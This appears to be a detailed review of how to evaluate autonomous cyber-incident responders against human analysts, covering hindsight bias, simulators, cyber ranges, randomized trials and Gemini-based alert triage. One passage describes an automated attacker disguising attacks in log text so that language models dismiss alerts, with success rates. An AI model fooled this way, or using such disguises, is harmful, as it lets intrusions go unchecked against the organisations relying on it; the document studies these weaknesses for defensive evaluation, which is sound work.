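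*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found larger effects than the earlier work. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Failure lowered the rating of a physician's decision by 1.36 points but a patient's by only 0.86. If people also blame software and analysts unequally for the same failure, a review of past incidents will be biased towards one of them, though the study did not test this. Experts also show this bias, although Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens it in medical decisions. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, summarises a study in which experienced anaesthesiologists reviewed pairs of cases that differed only in how badly the patient was injured. They were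 about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that results across many similar decisions help to estimate probabilities. A reviewer can learn much more about a rule for handling renamed-file alerts from the results of 500 alerts than from one encrypted server.

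A simulator's scoring can have a similar bias. Mohammadi Ruzbahani simulated a chemical plant in which a group of sensor readings stops changing because either a network link has failed or a hardware module has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour, while the plant drifts towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault occurred. The simulator tried every available action from the same starting point, which is impossible in a real plant.

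When each trial ran with the true cause in place, gathering evidence was the best choice in only about 1% of all decisions. The correct repair was nearly always among the options, and its score reflected its success, so investigating could only add delay. Mohammadi Ruzbahani therefore replayed the same history with the other cause and weighted the two results by the probability of each cause. Gathering evidence was then best in 15.5% of the decisions where the two causes were hard to tell apart. In a set with more high-stakes cases, it was best in 33.1% of such decisions when the plant had no backup channel. The trials involved faults rather than attacks, but a cyber defence test scored with hindsight would similarly favour a machine that acts at once over a person who investigates.

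### Different timing and reactive attackers

The machine decides at minute 1 and the person at minute 30, so they never face quite the same decision. By minute 30 she may have found the migration ticket, but other evidence may have gone stale, since an alert in the simulated plant stays valid for ten minutes unless the system repeats it. If the machine has already isolated the server, no attacker can log in to the computer she is investigating, so the evidence she would have seen never appears.

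To compare the safety of a machine and a person, a researcher has to let each act when it normally would and count harm from the same moment for both. Giving both the same evidence at minute 1 and comparing their choices would test their judgement, but it would remove the person's opportunity to learn more and the machine's advantage in speed.

The value of an early action also depends on what follows it. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani's simulation, the same fixed three-hour routine followed every first action. The routine did not use operators' reports or field checks, so asking for help never ranked as the best first action. A test of cyber defence could likewise make human approval look useless if nobody in the simulation acts on what the human finds.

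Attackers also react. An intruder who loses one computer may switch to another they already control, or start encrypting earlier than planned. Records of how intruders behaved while analysts took half an hour to respond may therefore not be a reliable guide to what they would do against software that responds in seconds. Mohammadi Ruzbahani's method assumes that nobody forges evidence or adapts to the defender, though Mohammadi Ruzbahani acknowledges that an attacker would break this assumption. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) studied a defence game against an attacker that learned as it played. People did slightly better in some rounds and software in others, which the overall average did not show.

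### Rare and very costly mistakes

Suppose an autonomous responder shuts down something vital once in 1,000 incidents, causing a loss of 50,000 units. This adds 50 units to its average loss per incident, more than the person's expected loss of 48.5 in the worked example. Yet a trial of 200 incidents has an 82% chance of including no such failure. An organisation would need about 3,000 incidents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. People also make rare, damaging mistakes, so a short trial can miss the worst failures of either.

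Large simulations have the same problem. Mohammadi Ruzbahani's dataset holds 9,908 decision points, but its most realistic test set had only 116 decisions in which the choice of action changed the probability of a shutdown, too few to rank the decision rules the software had learned. The paper therefore relies on a test set with a higher proportion of dangerous cases, which makes differences easier to detect, but the average over such a set does not estimate losses in ordinary operation. Exercises in which a hired team attacks a real system are even rarer. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) point out in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* that organisations typically run them only once, which rules out statistical inference.

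### How the choice of cases can mislead

Organisations usually let software handle the clear cases and send the rest to analysts, rather than dividing them at random. The invented figures below show how this can affect a comparison.

| | Easy cases handled correctly | Hard cases handled correctly | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 162 of 180 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| People | 19 of 20 (95%) | 108 of 180 (60%) | 127 of 200 (63.5%) |

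The machine appears far better overall, although people do better on both easy and hard cases. It scores well because nine-tenths of its cases are easy, while nine-tenths of the people's cases are hard. If each had handled 100 easy and 100 hard cases at the same rates, people would have scored 77.5% and the machine 70%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A study can make the same error if it measures the machine on one set of alerts and takes the human error rate from another.

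Separating easy from hard cases corrects the comparison only if someone classifies them before either responder acts. If analysts label a case "hard" because they got it wrong, the label depends on the result. Cases may also differ within each class. For example, analysts might receive the hard cases with missing logs while the machine receives those with full logs. People also handled only 20 easy cases, so one more mistake would have lowered their score on them to the machine's 90%.

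The percentages also give every mistake equal weight, although a missed attack and a wrongful containment can cause very different losses. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani's high-stakes test set, a simple rule that never investigated made the right choice between investigating and acting 86% of the time, the highest score of any method. Its average regret was still more than three times that of the best learned rule. Regret also depends on which repair a rule selected and how much loss each mistake caused, which the 86% doesn't measure.

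### Replays and shadow mode

The easiest remedy is to replay recorded incidents. Researchers give the machine the evidence up to the moment of decision and note what it would do. The record shows what happens next only if the machine chooses the action that the defenders took. *contextual* (2018), a guide to software for testing decision rules, describes such logs as partial feedback for this reason. Replay also requires the log to contain whatever the machine would have looked at. If the machine would have searched the planning records at minute 2, but nobody saved a copy of them as they stood then, the replay can't show what it would have found.

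Shadow mode applies the same idea to live incidents. The system records the actions it would have taken without carrying them out, while people respond as usual. It can query live systems, so missing records are less of a problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that evaluators can collect a tool's recommendations without showing them to the people who decide. Hiding them matters because an analyst who sees the machine's proposal no longer provides an independent comparison.

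Shadow mode is better at revealing wrongful containment than at measuring prevented damage. If the machine would have isolated a server that people left running, and the suspicious activity turns out to have been a migration, the machine was clearly wrong. If the activity was an attack, investigators can count the files encrypted after the machine would have isolated the server. But to treat all of that damage as preventable, they must assume that isolation would have worked and that the attacker had no other way in. When people contained something the machine would have ignored, the outcome of ignoring it remains unknown.

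### Random assignment

An organisation could randomly assign each incident to the machine or to people as soon as the first alert arrives. With enough incidents, both would receive a similar mix of easy and hard cases, even if nobody recorded what made some cases harder. Few organisations would assign incidents randomly when a hospital's medication system is at risk, so such trials are realistic mainly for low-stakes cases. Applying the results to critical servers requires assuming that the machine has the same strengths and weaknesses there.

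*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) shows that security teams can run randomized experiments. Analysts who sorted suspicious emails with an agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer, found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as analysts without it. Both groups included human analysts and only sorted emails, so the trial does not show whether software should contain attacks on its own.

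Randomisation doesn't reveal the counterfactual outcome of any single case, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that it can reveal which of two groups makes more errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts with software advice and analysts without it each receive 1,000 alerts at random. Those without advice contain 200 and leave 30 attacks running. Those with advice contain 240 and leave 15 attacks running. Nobody knows how many of the containments were wrongful, because nobody knows the number of attacks, *A*, in each thousand. But each group must have contained *A* minus the attacks it missed, and its other containments were wrongful. Therefore:

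*total errors = missed attacks + wrongful containments = 2 × missed attacks + all containments − A*

This gives 260 − *A* errors without advice and 270 − *A* with it. Random assignment makes *A* about the same in both groups, so it cancels out, and the advised analysts make 10 more errors. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a wrongful containment, the weighted totals become 530 − *A* and 405 − *A*, and the advised analysts do better.

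The method assumes that chance decides who gets advice, that every kind of case has some chance of being in either group, and that the advice affects the outcome only through the analyst's decision. It also depends on missed attacks being discovered, which is less certain on a computer network than in a court, where a defendant's failure to appear is recorded. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in a Wisconsin trial of risk scores for bail. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would have produced more errors. For software acting alone, the method gives only a range of possible error rates, because nobody observes what would have happened without containment in cases that people contained but the software would have left alone.

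If a coin toss decides whether an analyst sees the machine's advice on each alert, the advice she sees on half her cases may change how she handles the other half. She may come to trust the machine too much, ignore it, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi show that assigning advice case by case gives biased results under all three patterns. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose randomising people instead, so that some always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop at randomly chosen times. This assumes that analysts don't influence one another, which is doubtful in a team that shares a room and a queue of alerts. Alerts from the same intrusion also need to be assigned together, because one responder's containment changes what the other sees.

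### Estimates from another policy's records

If an organisation can't run an experiment, it can try to estimate from its analysts' records how a new policy would have performed. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends it particularly where a controlled experiment would be impractical or unethical.

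A common method uses the cases in which the old policy did what the new one would do, and gives more weight to those where that action was rare. Suppose analysts isolated one in five laptops after a certain alert, and the new policy would isolate all of them. Each isolated laptop then counts five times, once for itself and once for each of four similar laptops that the analysts left connected. This works only if the laptops were similar. If analysts isolated laptops whose owners sounded alarmed on the phone, and the log doesn't include the calls, the isolated laptops were probably in more danger than the rest.

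The method also fails if the old policy never took the action in question. A company that has never isolated its payment server has no results to reweight. Fixed rules often cause this problem because they always choose the same action in the same situation. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extended off-policy evaluation to some policies of this kind and used it to improve coupon targeting on an online platform. But attackers, unlike shoppers, can study a policy in order to defeat it, and a company has far less data on serious intrusions than an online platform has on its shoppers.

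### Expert panels

Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, reviewers re-examine it from the point of view of the person who made it. A security team could give outside experts a file containing only the information available at the time and ask which response they would have chosen. The file should leave out the outcome, since knowing it swayed the anaesthesiologists, and should also conceal whether a machine or a person decided. The experts should review decisions that turned out well alongside those that didn't.

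The main assumption is that the file matches what the responder could have known. A machine's inputs are easy to save, but an analyst may have relied on a conversation or on her memory of last month's migration. Experts can also be wrong even when they don't know the outcome. Ligo and colleagues warn that overconfidence and sticking too close to an initial figure can make expert estimates of cyber risk wildly inaccurate. A panel that deliberates for an afternoon can judge whether a decision was reasonable, but not what a tired analyst would have done in ten minutes at 3 a.m. To estimate that, the experts would need the same time limit and access to colleagues and records.

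### One action, a policy or a whole organisation

Whether the machine or the human is safer can depend on whether we compare single actions or policies. For a single action, we might compare the harm from isolating a server now with the harm from investigating first. A policy covers many incidents, including those that nobody has time to examine. Suppose 100 alerts arrive overnight and 30 are attacks. An analyst is right about 95% of the alerts she examines, but she only has time for 40 and leaves the other 60 alone. If the attacks are spread evenly, she is right about 38 of the 40, and leaving the others alone is correct for 42 of the 60, for a total of 80 out of 100. A machine that is right about 85% of all the alerts does better over the night, even though the analyst is more accurate on the alerts she examines.

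Comparing organisations also includes the effects of changes that follow the software's arrival. The company may employ fewer analysts, and those who remain may get less practice. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the immediate effect of assistance, when someone receives it for the first time, from its global effect, when everyone receives it for every decision. The difference is the effect of growing used to it. If advice at first prevents five errors per hundred cases but habit later adds eight, full deployment causes a net increase of three errors per hundred, even though a one-day trial would have shown an improvement. They also measure how people perform when they lose the tool after long use. This matters in security because an attacker may disable the automated responder before doing anything else.

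Organisations that buy such software may also have better logs and more staff than those that don't, so simply comparing their losses could overstate the software's benefit. Comparing Co-op with Marks and Spencer, two British retailers attacked in 2025, has the same weakness, since they differed in more than their responses. A company with many sites could install the software at them in random order and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This comparison would be fair only if the sites had separate networks and attackers didn't simply move on to the sites without the software.

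## Tests in simulators and cyber ranges

Researchers can avoid much of the missing-outcome problem by attacking a network they have built. They then know which activity is malicious and can repeat the same attack against a different defender. A simulator is a software model of a network and its logs. A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines for testing attacks and defences. In both, researchers decide how the attacker behaves, who or what represents the human responder, and how much each kind of harm counts, and these decisions can determine which responder looks safer.

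### Human review against automatic containment

The most direct comparison comes from Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, 343 managed devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, based on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with innocent activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. It labels every event, so the true state of the network is always known.

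In the containment test, 73 attacks began within a day and a half. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review. Under one policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under the other, if the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the software immediately isolated whatever the alert concerned. It closed alerts classified as benign and sent the rest to a human.

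| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful containments | Not reported | 2 of 16 actions a day |

Only 39 of the 73 attacks raised an alert, so the other 34 were out of reach of both policies.

Each median covers only the attacks that the policy contained, and the machine contained about half as many as the human policy, so the medians don't show that the machine was 20 minutes faster on the same attacks. An attack that the machine never contained doesn't lengthen its median, however much damage the attack does. If we rank all 39 attacks that raised an alert by how quickly each policy contained them, with the uncontained ones last, the median is the 20th attack. The human policy contained its 20th attack after 28.7 minutes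 or a little more, while the machine contained only 17 attacks in total.

This rough estimate assumes that damage grows steadily until containment, that the medians are typical, and that the human policy also contained the machine's 17 attacks. The machine saves about 20 minutes on each of those, or 337 minutes in total, but it misses 15 attacks that the human policy would have stopped after 28.7 minutes. If those 15 attacks would otherwise last more than about 51 minutes, the human policy leads to less total damage. Many real intrusions last for days, so under these assumptions human review is safer even without counting wrongful containment.

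However, Canale simulated the human analyst by drawing each review delay at random from a distribution meant to represent working hours. These delays don't grow when alerts pile up, as a real analyst's would. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews would take nearly 13 hours a day. The study measures wrongful action by the machine but doesn't report how often the human policy isolated something harmless, although 49 of the 114 alerts were false alarms.

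The machine's mistakes included isolating an engineer during an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced its actions from 16 to 14 a day and the wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. Over a day and a half, that is about one fewer wrongful action, too small a difference to show whether the stricter threshold helps.

The share of wrongful actions also depends on how common attacks are. The simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If there were one attack a week and everything else stayed the same, each month the machine would contain about one attack and wrongly isolate something about 60 times. Canale concludes that automatic containment suits only a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little.

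### Attacks that the model dismissed

Dismissed alerts probably explain most of the machine's shortfall. Canale tested two of Google's Gemini models on the same 39 attacks, and each closed about 90% of the false alarms. But analysts would never have seen 17 of the attacks with the smaller model, or 12 with Gemini 4, because the models also closed every alert for those attacks. The description of the containment test doesn't specify which model's verdicts it used, so its result can't be matched to either error rate.

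A confidence threshold is useful only if a model's stated confidence tracks how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Smaller models that Canale had trained on labelled alerts stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example did. A threshold would therefore either let all of their verdicts through or block them all.

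Attackers can also influence the verdict through log text they control, such as the names of their programs. In Canale's tests, crude planted instructions rarely worked. An automated attacker did better by making its activity look like routine work, checking the verdict and trying again. Within eight attempts, it got the smaller model to close 56% of the attacks that model had previously kept open. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases, all on the first of up to four attempts. The models were instructed to treat log text as untrusted data, but a false description of an attack contains no instruction for them to ignore.

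Most individual attempts failed, and the model labeled the activity malicious in over 80% of them, so a defender could treat repeated probing as a warning. A real attacker usually can't see the model's label, but if the software isolates machines automatically, the attacker can infer from each isolation that a disguise has failed.

Canale uses a fixed policy to decide which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model reviews the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these straight to analysts, leaving 25 that the model could wrongly dismiss. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it dismissed four attacks in three new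 periods.

The policy also worked against the automated attacker, which tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Twice it got the model to close an alert, but each time the attack had triggered another alert that the attacker couldn't alter. Seven attacks are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

A fixed policy is also limited by what the people who wrote it anticipated. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks. These tests measured which attacks reach an analyst, not how quickly anyone would contain them. A similar policy could restrict which machines a model may isolate, but that would need its own test.

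### People and machines in the same cyber range

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested real people as well as software. They used Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, to build a network of 37 virtual machines for an organisation that tracks maintenance and buys spare parts. An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to spread through it. Lore's "Guided" version followed the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "Exploratory" version chose targets more randomly and compromised more machines. Simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged on to other computers.

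A defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The defender had no command to reverse either action, so the harm from an early mistake kept growing until the test ended.

The score counts damage from both the attack and the response. At every time step, it adds points for each machine the attacker controls, according to how much the organisation values the confidentiality and integrity of its data. It also adds points for each machine the defender has switched off, according to how much the organisation values its availability, and half as many for each machine the defender has blocked. For example, an employee's computer adds 7 points a step if the attacker controls it, 5 if it is off and 2.5 if it is blocked.

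Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and one followed a fixed rule of responding to every alert. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts added. Five people with experience of log analysis also defended the network, three against Guided and two against Exploratory. The table gives average costs (lower is better) with simulated employees present.

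| Defender | Attack cost, Guided | Defence cost, Guided | Total, Guided | Total, Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Agent trained with alert errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without alert errors | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the Exploratory attacker, the people's total cost was a third of the best agent's. Against the Guided attacker, the active agents allowed less attack damage than the people did, but they shut down so much of the network that their response did more harm than the attack. Doing nothing had a slightly lower cost than the people's average, because the Guided attacker compromised few valuable machines. One of the three people did better than doing nothing, with a total cost of 2,372.

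Nyberg and colleagues attribute the people's low costs to their skill at avoiding false alerts. But the people could also search the logs on a dashboard, while the agents received a simplified list of attack steps. To avoid missing attacks, the researchers had translated most kinds of alert into attack steps, including many that innocent activity can trigger. Some of the agents' mistakes may therefore come from this translation and not from poor decisions, and an agent that could read the logs might do better.

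The test also included only five people, who each defended the network once, while each automated defender had about 30 attempts. The results show that experienced people can beat these agents in this network, but five human attempts are too few to reliably estimate how often people make serious mistakes.

### The effect of employees and of the weights

The simulated employees' ordinary work triggered false alerts, which greatly raised some defenders' costs. Against Guided, the agent trained with alert errors had a total cost of 3,214 without employees, compared with 2,904 for doing nothing. Adding employees raised its cost to 5,812, about twice that of doing nothing. The fixed rule's cost doubled. Its attack cost also rose, perhaps because Lore gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts. Against Exploratory, employees raised the active machines' costs by only 5% to 14%, because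 that attacker triggered many alerts by itself.

A test without legitimate users can make an aggressive responder look much safer than it is, because there is no ordinary work for it to mistake for an attack. Nyberg and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation on virtual machines in which the network had only four computers and no users except the attacker.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to each kind of harm. The table's totals weight a point of attack damage and a point of lost availability equally, but a company with valuable secrets might care far more about attack damage. If attack damage counted ten times as much, the best defender against Guided under equal weights would become the worst. The totals would be 20,707 for the agent trained with alert errors, 22,225 for the people, 22,836 for the fixed rule, 26,120 for the other agent and 28,830 for doing nothing.

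The agent trained with alert errors scores better than the people once attack damage counts about seven times as much as lost availability. This figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of 486 points in attack cost, and the people's attack costs had a standard deviation of 497. Against Exploratory, the people had lower attack and defence costs than any active machine, so on those averages no weighting would put one ahead.

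### Language models in the CAGE challenges

Much of the earlier research used CybORG, a simulator for training cyber agents. An international defence research partnership uses it to run the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which researchers submit automated defenders. The fourth challenge divides a network among five defenders. Each sees only its own part and can send the others just eight bits per step. The defenders can inspect a machine, plant a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore the machine or block traffic. Simulated users work on the network and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message.

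*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used this simulator to compare language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents, based on one of the best competition entries, scored −493 on average, while a team of language models scored −2,547 (closer to zero is better). The language models also took about 104 times as long to complete a test. Against one attacker, which concentrated on disrupting a few critical machines, they scored worse than no defence at all.

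That last result reflects the scoring as much as the language models. The reward subtracts points when users can't reach a service, whether an attacker or a defender has interrupted it. Until users notice a loss of service, it subtracts nothing for an intruder who holds administrative rights. Castro and colleagues criticise the reward for this because many real attackers steal data without interrupting anything. In the Swedish range, by contrast, every compromised machine added to the penalty.

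The language models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them about the reward, which the trained agents had practised with. The researchers simply asked them to defend a network as a security expert would, but warned them that restoring a machine disrupts users. That warning may be why the models avoided restoring machines. They also made factual mistakes, such as attributing one defender's message to another.

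These results are now mainly of historical interest. The defending team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each experiment ran for only two episodes. No people took part, so the tests show that specialised training beat an early language model at one game, but not whether either would have been safer than an analyst.

### What "23% faster" means

Gao and colleagues designed a language-model responder to minimise recovery time. It achieved recovery up to 23% faster than three larger models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3). The comparison had no human baseline. The underlying theory measures recovery in minutes, but the comparison counted each action in a plan as one unit of time, or two if GPT-5.2 judged the action superfluous or less effective. A plan that didn't lead to full recovery counted as 20 units.

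The improvement is therefore in the number and quality of the planned steps, and disconnecting a cable counts as one step, just as rebuilding a server does. GPT-5.2 both judged the plans and helped the agent revise its guesses about the attacker's tactics, so it may have favoured plans that followed from its own advice.

The score also omits the time needed to make the plan. On one data-centre processor, the agent took about 20 minutes to produce a plan of five actions. In the attack that ThreatDown's analysts faced, the ransomware encrypted a second machine after only 11 minutes. The agent might help with the later stages of recovery, but a person or another system would have to contain the attack first. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that planning would take even longer on more complex networks.

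The test incidents came from recorded datasets, so no attacker could react to the plan. In a test of how well the model predicted alerts, it did worst on normal activity, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. The researchers explain that false alarms follow no clear pattern. A responder that can't predict what false alarms look like may have trouble recognising them, which matters for containment.

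### From simulators to real networks

Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator before moving them to the cyber range. Every defensive command succeeds in the simulator, but some commands never ran in the range, for instance because the monitoring system's queue was full. An early version of the blocking command also stopped the affected machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers removed that ability.

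The researchers had also accidentally left monitoring software off the first machine that Lore controlled, so no defender could see or isolate it. Lore always kept a foothold in the range, whereas a defender in the simulator could shut the attacker out completely. For several rounds, Lore also malfunctioned and did very little. The researchers at first credited the defenders with stopping it, and discovered the fault only when the baseline defender, which did nothing, scored just as well.

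Real logs are often less complete than simulated ones. Canale's simulator records every layer of the network and keeps full tables linking people to their devices, which makes it easier to connect the signs of an attack. Canale also tried the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include the activity of a team hired to simulate an attack. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the methods detected that team's activity only once. Neither an autonomous responder nor an analyst who waits for alerts can contain an attack that triggers no alerts.

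Commercial security products pose a different problem because they may already include an autonomous responder. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built a test network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used product that monitors computers and accounts and can respond to attacks by itself. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. They set out to evaluate language models that choose Defender's security settings between attacks, not to test containment.

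Microsoft Defender's automatic response still intervened, because alerts left over from earlier trials had raised the machines' risk ratings. In several consecutive runs, it contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attack tool before the tool could produce useful data. This would help a company under attack, but it means that two runs of the same attack are not comparable, because the product's response depends on what happened in earlier runs. It is also hard to tell whether a language model's settings or Microsoft's software stopped the attack, since Microsoft doesn't reveal how the software reaches each decision.

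A company's computers also accumulate old alerts, so the same innocent activity might lead to isolation on one laptop and not on another. A simulator that starts every trial from a clean state can't show how often this happens. Simulated alerts may be far more reliable than real ones. More than half of the alerts in Canale's containment test related to real attacks, but Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams' network alerts in which only 0.01% did. They also cite an assessment of eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks.

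To make their trials comparable, Prinos and Brush cleared old alerts and reconnected isolated machines after every run. A program could do most of this, but although Microsoft's product could contain a user account automatically, a person had to log in to Microsoft's website to release it.

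## Experiments with human defenders and analysts

To work out what a person would have done in an incident, we need to know how responders make decisions, but the profession has written little about this. *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis* (Spring and Illari, 2018) examined the standards and guides that tell responders how to investigate, including documents from international standards bodies and US intelligence agencies. It found plenty of advice on single tasks, such as collecting logs, but little on what to do first when time is short, which technique suits which situation, or when a few pieces of evidence justify a broader conclusion. NIST, the US standards institute, tells responders to use a methodical approach but doesn't supply one. Its main incident guide spends about two pages on setting priorities, a topic that almost no other document in the review covers.

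Spring and Illari think that responders learn these things from colleagues, as apprentices do. They reviewed written advice and didn't observe anyone at work, so their findings don't show that responders decide badly. But two competent teams may have learned to treat the same renaming alert differently, one by isolating the server and the other by phoning its owner. The human response that a machine is compared with therefore varies from team to team, and an experiment measures only its participants. The best responders are also hard for outsiders to study, because secrecy agreements are common and investigators now avoid publishing methods that attackers could read. Spring and Illari still recommend two case studies from 1988 and 1992 as some of the better accounts of how an investigator thinks.

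### People and software against the same attacker

Aref and colleagues had people and software play the same defence game. The defender protects a small cloud network with six points that an attacker could exploit, each holding a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender picks one point to protect, and the attacker, a program that learns from its results, picks one to attack. The attack succeeds unless both pick the same point.

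The 80 human players worked in software or IT and signed up through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Half saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of where the attacker might go next. Similarly, one of the two automated defenders learned only from its rewards, while the other also used the forecasts. Each played the game 40 times.

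| Rounds | Share of attacker's moves made at random | Who protected more data on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | Both groups of people |
| 11–20 | 32% | Both automated defenders |
| 21–30 | 16% | Both groups of people |
| 31–40 | 8% | Both groups of people |

In the last ten rounds, people with forecasts did best, followed by people without forecasts, software with forecasts, and software without forecasts. In rounds 11 to 20, software without forecasts had done best. The last stage is the most relevant to security because by then the attacker was mostly choosing its targets deliberately. The first stage is the least informative because the automated defenders were also experimenting, making 90% of their moves at random at the start and reducing this to 5% over the game.

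All these differences are small, partly because of the scoring. The score is the share of the data that stays protected in a round, and an attacker can compromise only one point at a time. If all six points held equal amounts of data, a defender who lost every round would still score 83%. The human group with forecasts averaged 85.9%, and the group without them averaged 85.3%. A defender choosing at random would average about 86.1% against an attacker doing the same. Random choices would probably do worse against the attacker's later moves, but the overall averages still make it hard to tell skill from luck.

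Aref and colleagues report the gap between people and software without testing it statistically. The spread of results among the 40 people reflects differences in ability and attention, whereas the spread among 40 runs of one program reflects only different random numbers. The four settings also weren't arms of one randomised experiment. Even the two groups of people were self-selected, since each worker accepted one of two job listings posted on the same morning. The forecasts may have attracted different people, or they may have made no difference. The gap of 0.6 percentage points between these two groups could easily be chance, and a study of this size could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

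People showed a much clearer tendency to repeat a defence that had worked and abandon one that had failed. After a success, they protected the same point again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without, compared with 17% for a random choice. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. The habit is natural, but it gives a slight advantage to an attacker who has noticed it, because after a failed defence the point the person has just been protecting is more likely than usual to be open.

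The game leaves out most of what makes containment difficult. The attacker waits for the defender to move, so people weren't penalized for taking six to eight minutes over a session that the software finished in a tenth of a second. There are no false alarms, and the reported score doesn't count any harm from protecting the wrong point. The results therefore compare how well people and software predict an opponent's next move, and don't show which is more likely to isolate a server during a migration.

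Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, used a game that is closer to the work of a SOC. Players watch incoming alerts and can analyse a machine, remove malicious software or restore a service. They face one of two automated attackers. Beeline is fast and already has the route to its target, while Meander searches the network slowly for something worth attacking. At first, people had more difficulty stopping Beeline. We would expect this if people perform worst when they have little time, but Beeline also has better information than Meander, so speed may be only part of the reason.

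*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, by the same researchers, used the game to test a computer model of a human defender. The model is based on the theory that people choose actions by recalling how similar past situations turned out. It made decisions similar to people's against two kinds of attacker. Large simulations could use such a model to represent the human responder, whom Canale represented only with random review delays. The model would first have to reproduce people's rare, serious mistakes as well as their typical choices, and a short game provides few examples of such mistakes.

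### Sorting phishing emails with an agent

Bono's phishing trial is better suited to measuring how a machine affects professionals, because it used working analysts and assigned them to groups at random. However, Bono's employer, Microsoft, sells the agent, and the analysts sorted emails rather than containing an attack. The 167 analysts came from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails drawn from a set that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 received the emails in random order with no help. A second group of 56 received the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, and also saw its verdicts and explanations. A third group of 59 received the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

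The headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, depends on a calculation made after the trial. Every participant judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated how productive the second group would have been if it had looked only at the emails the agent flagged, which is how the product normally operates. About 83% of the improvement comes from skipping the unflagged emails, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original set of 93 emails, 11 of which were malicious. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, and a fifth of all emails are malicious, the improvement falls to 3.1 times.

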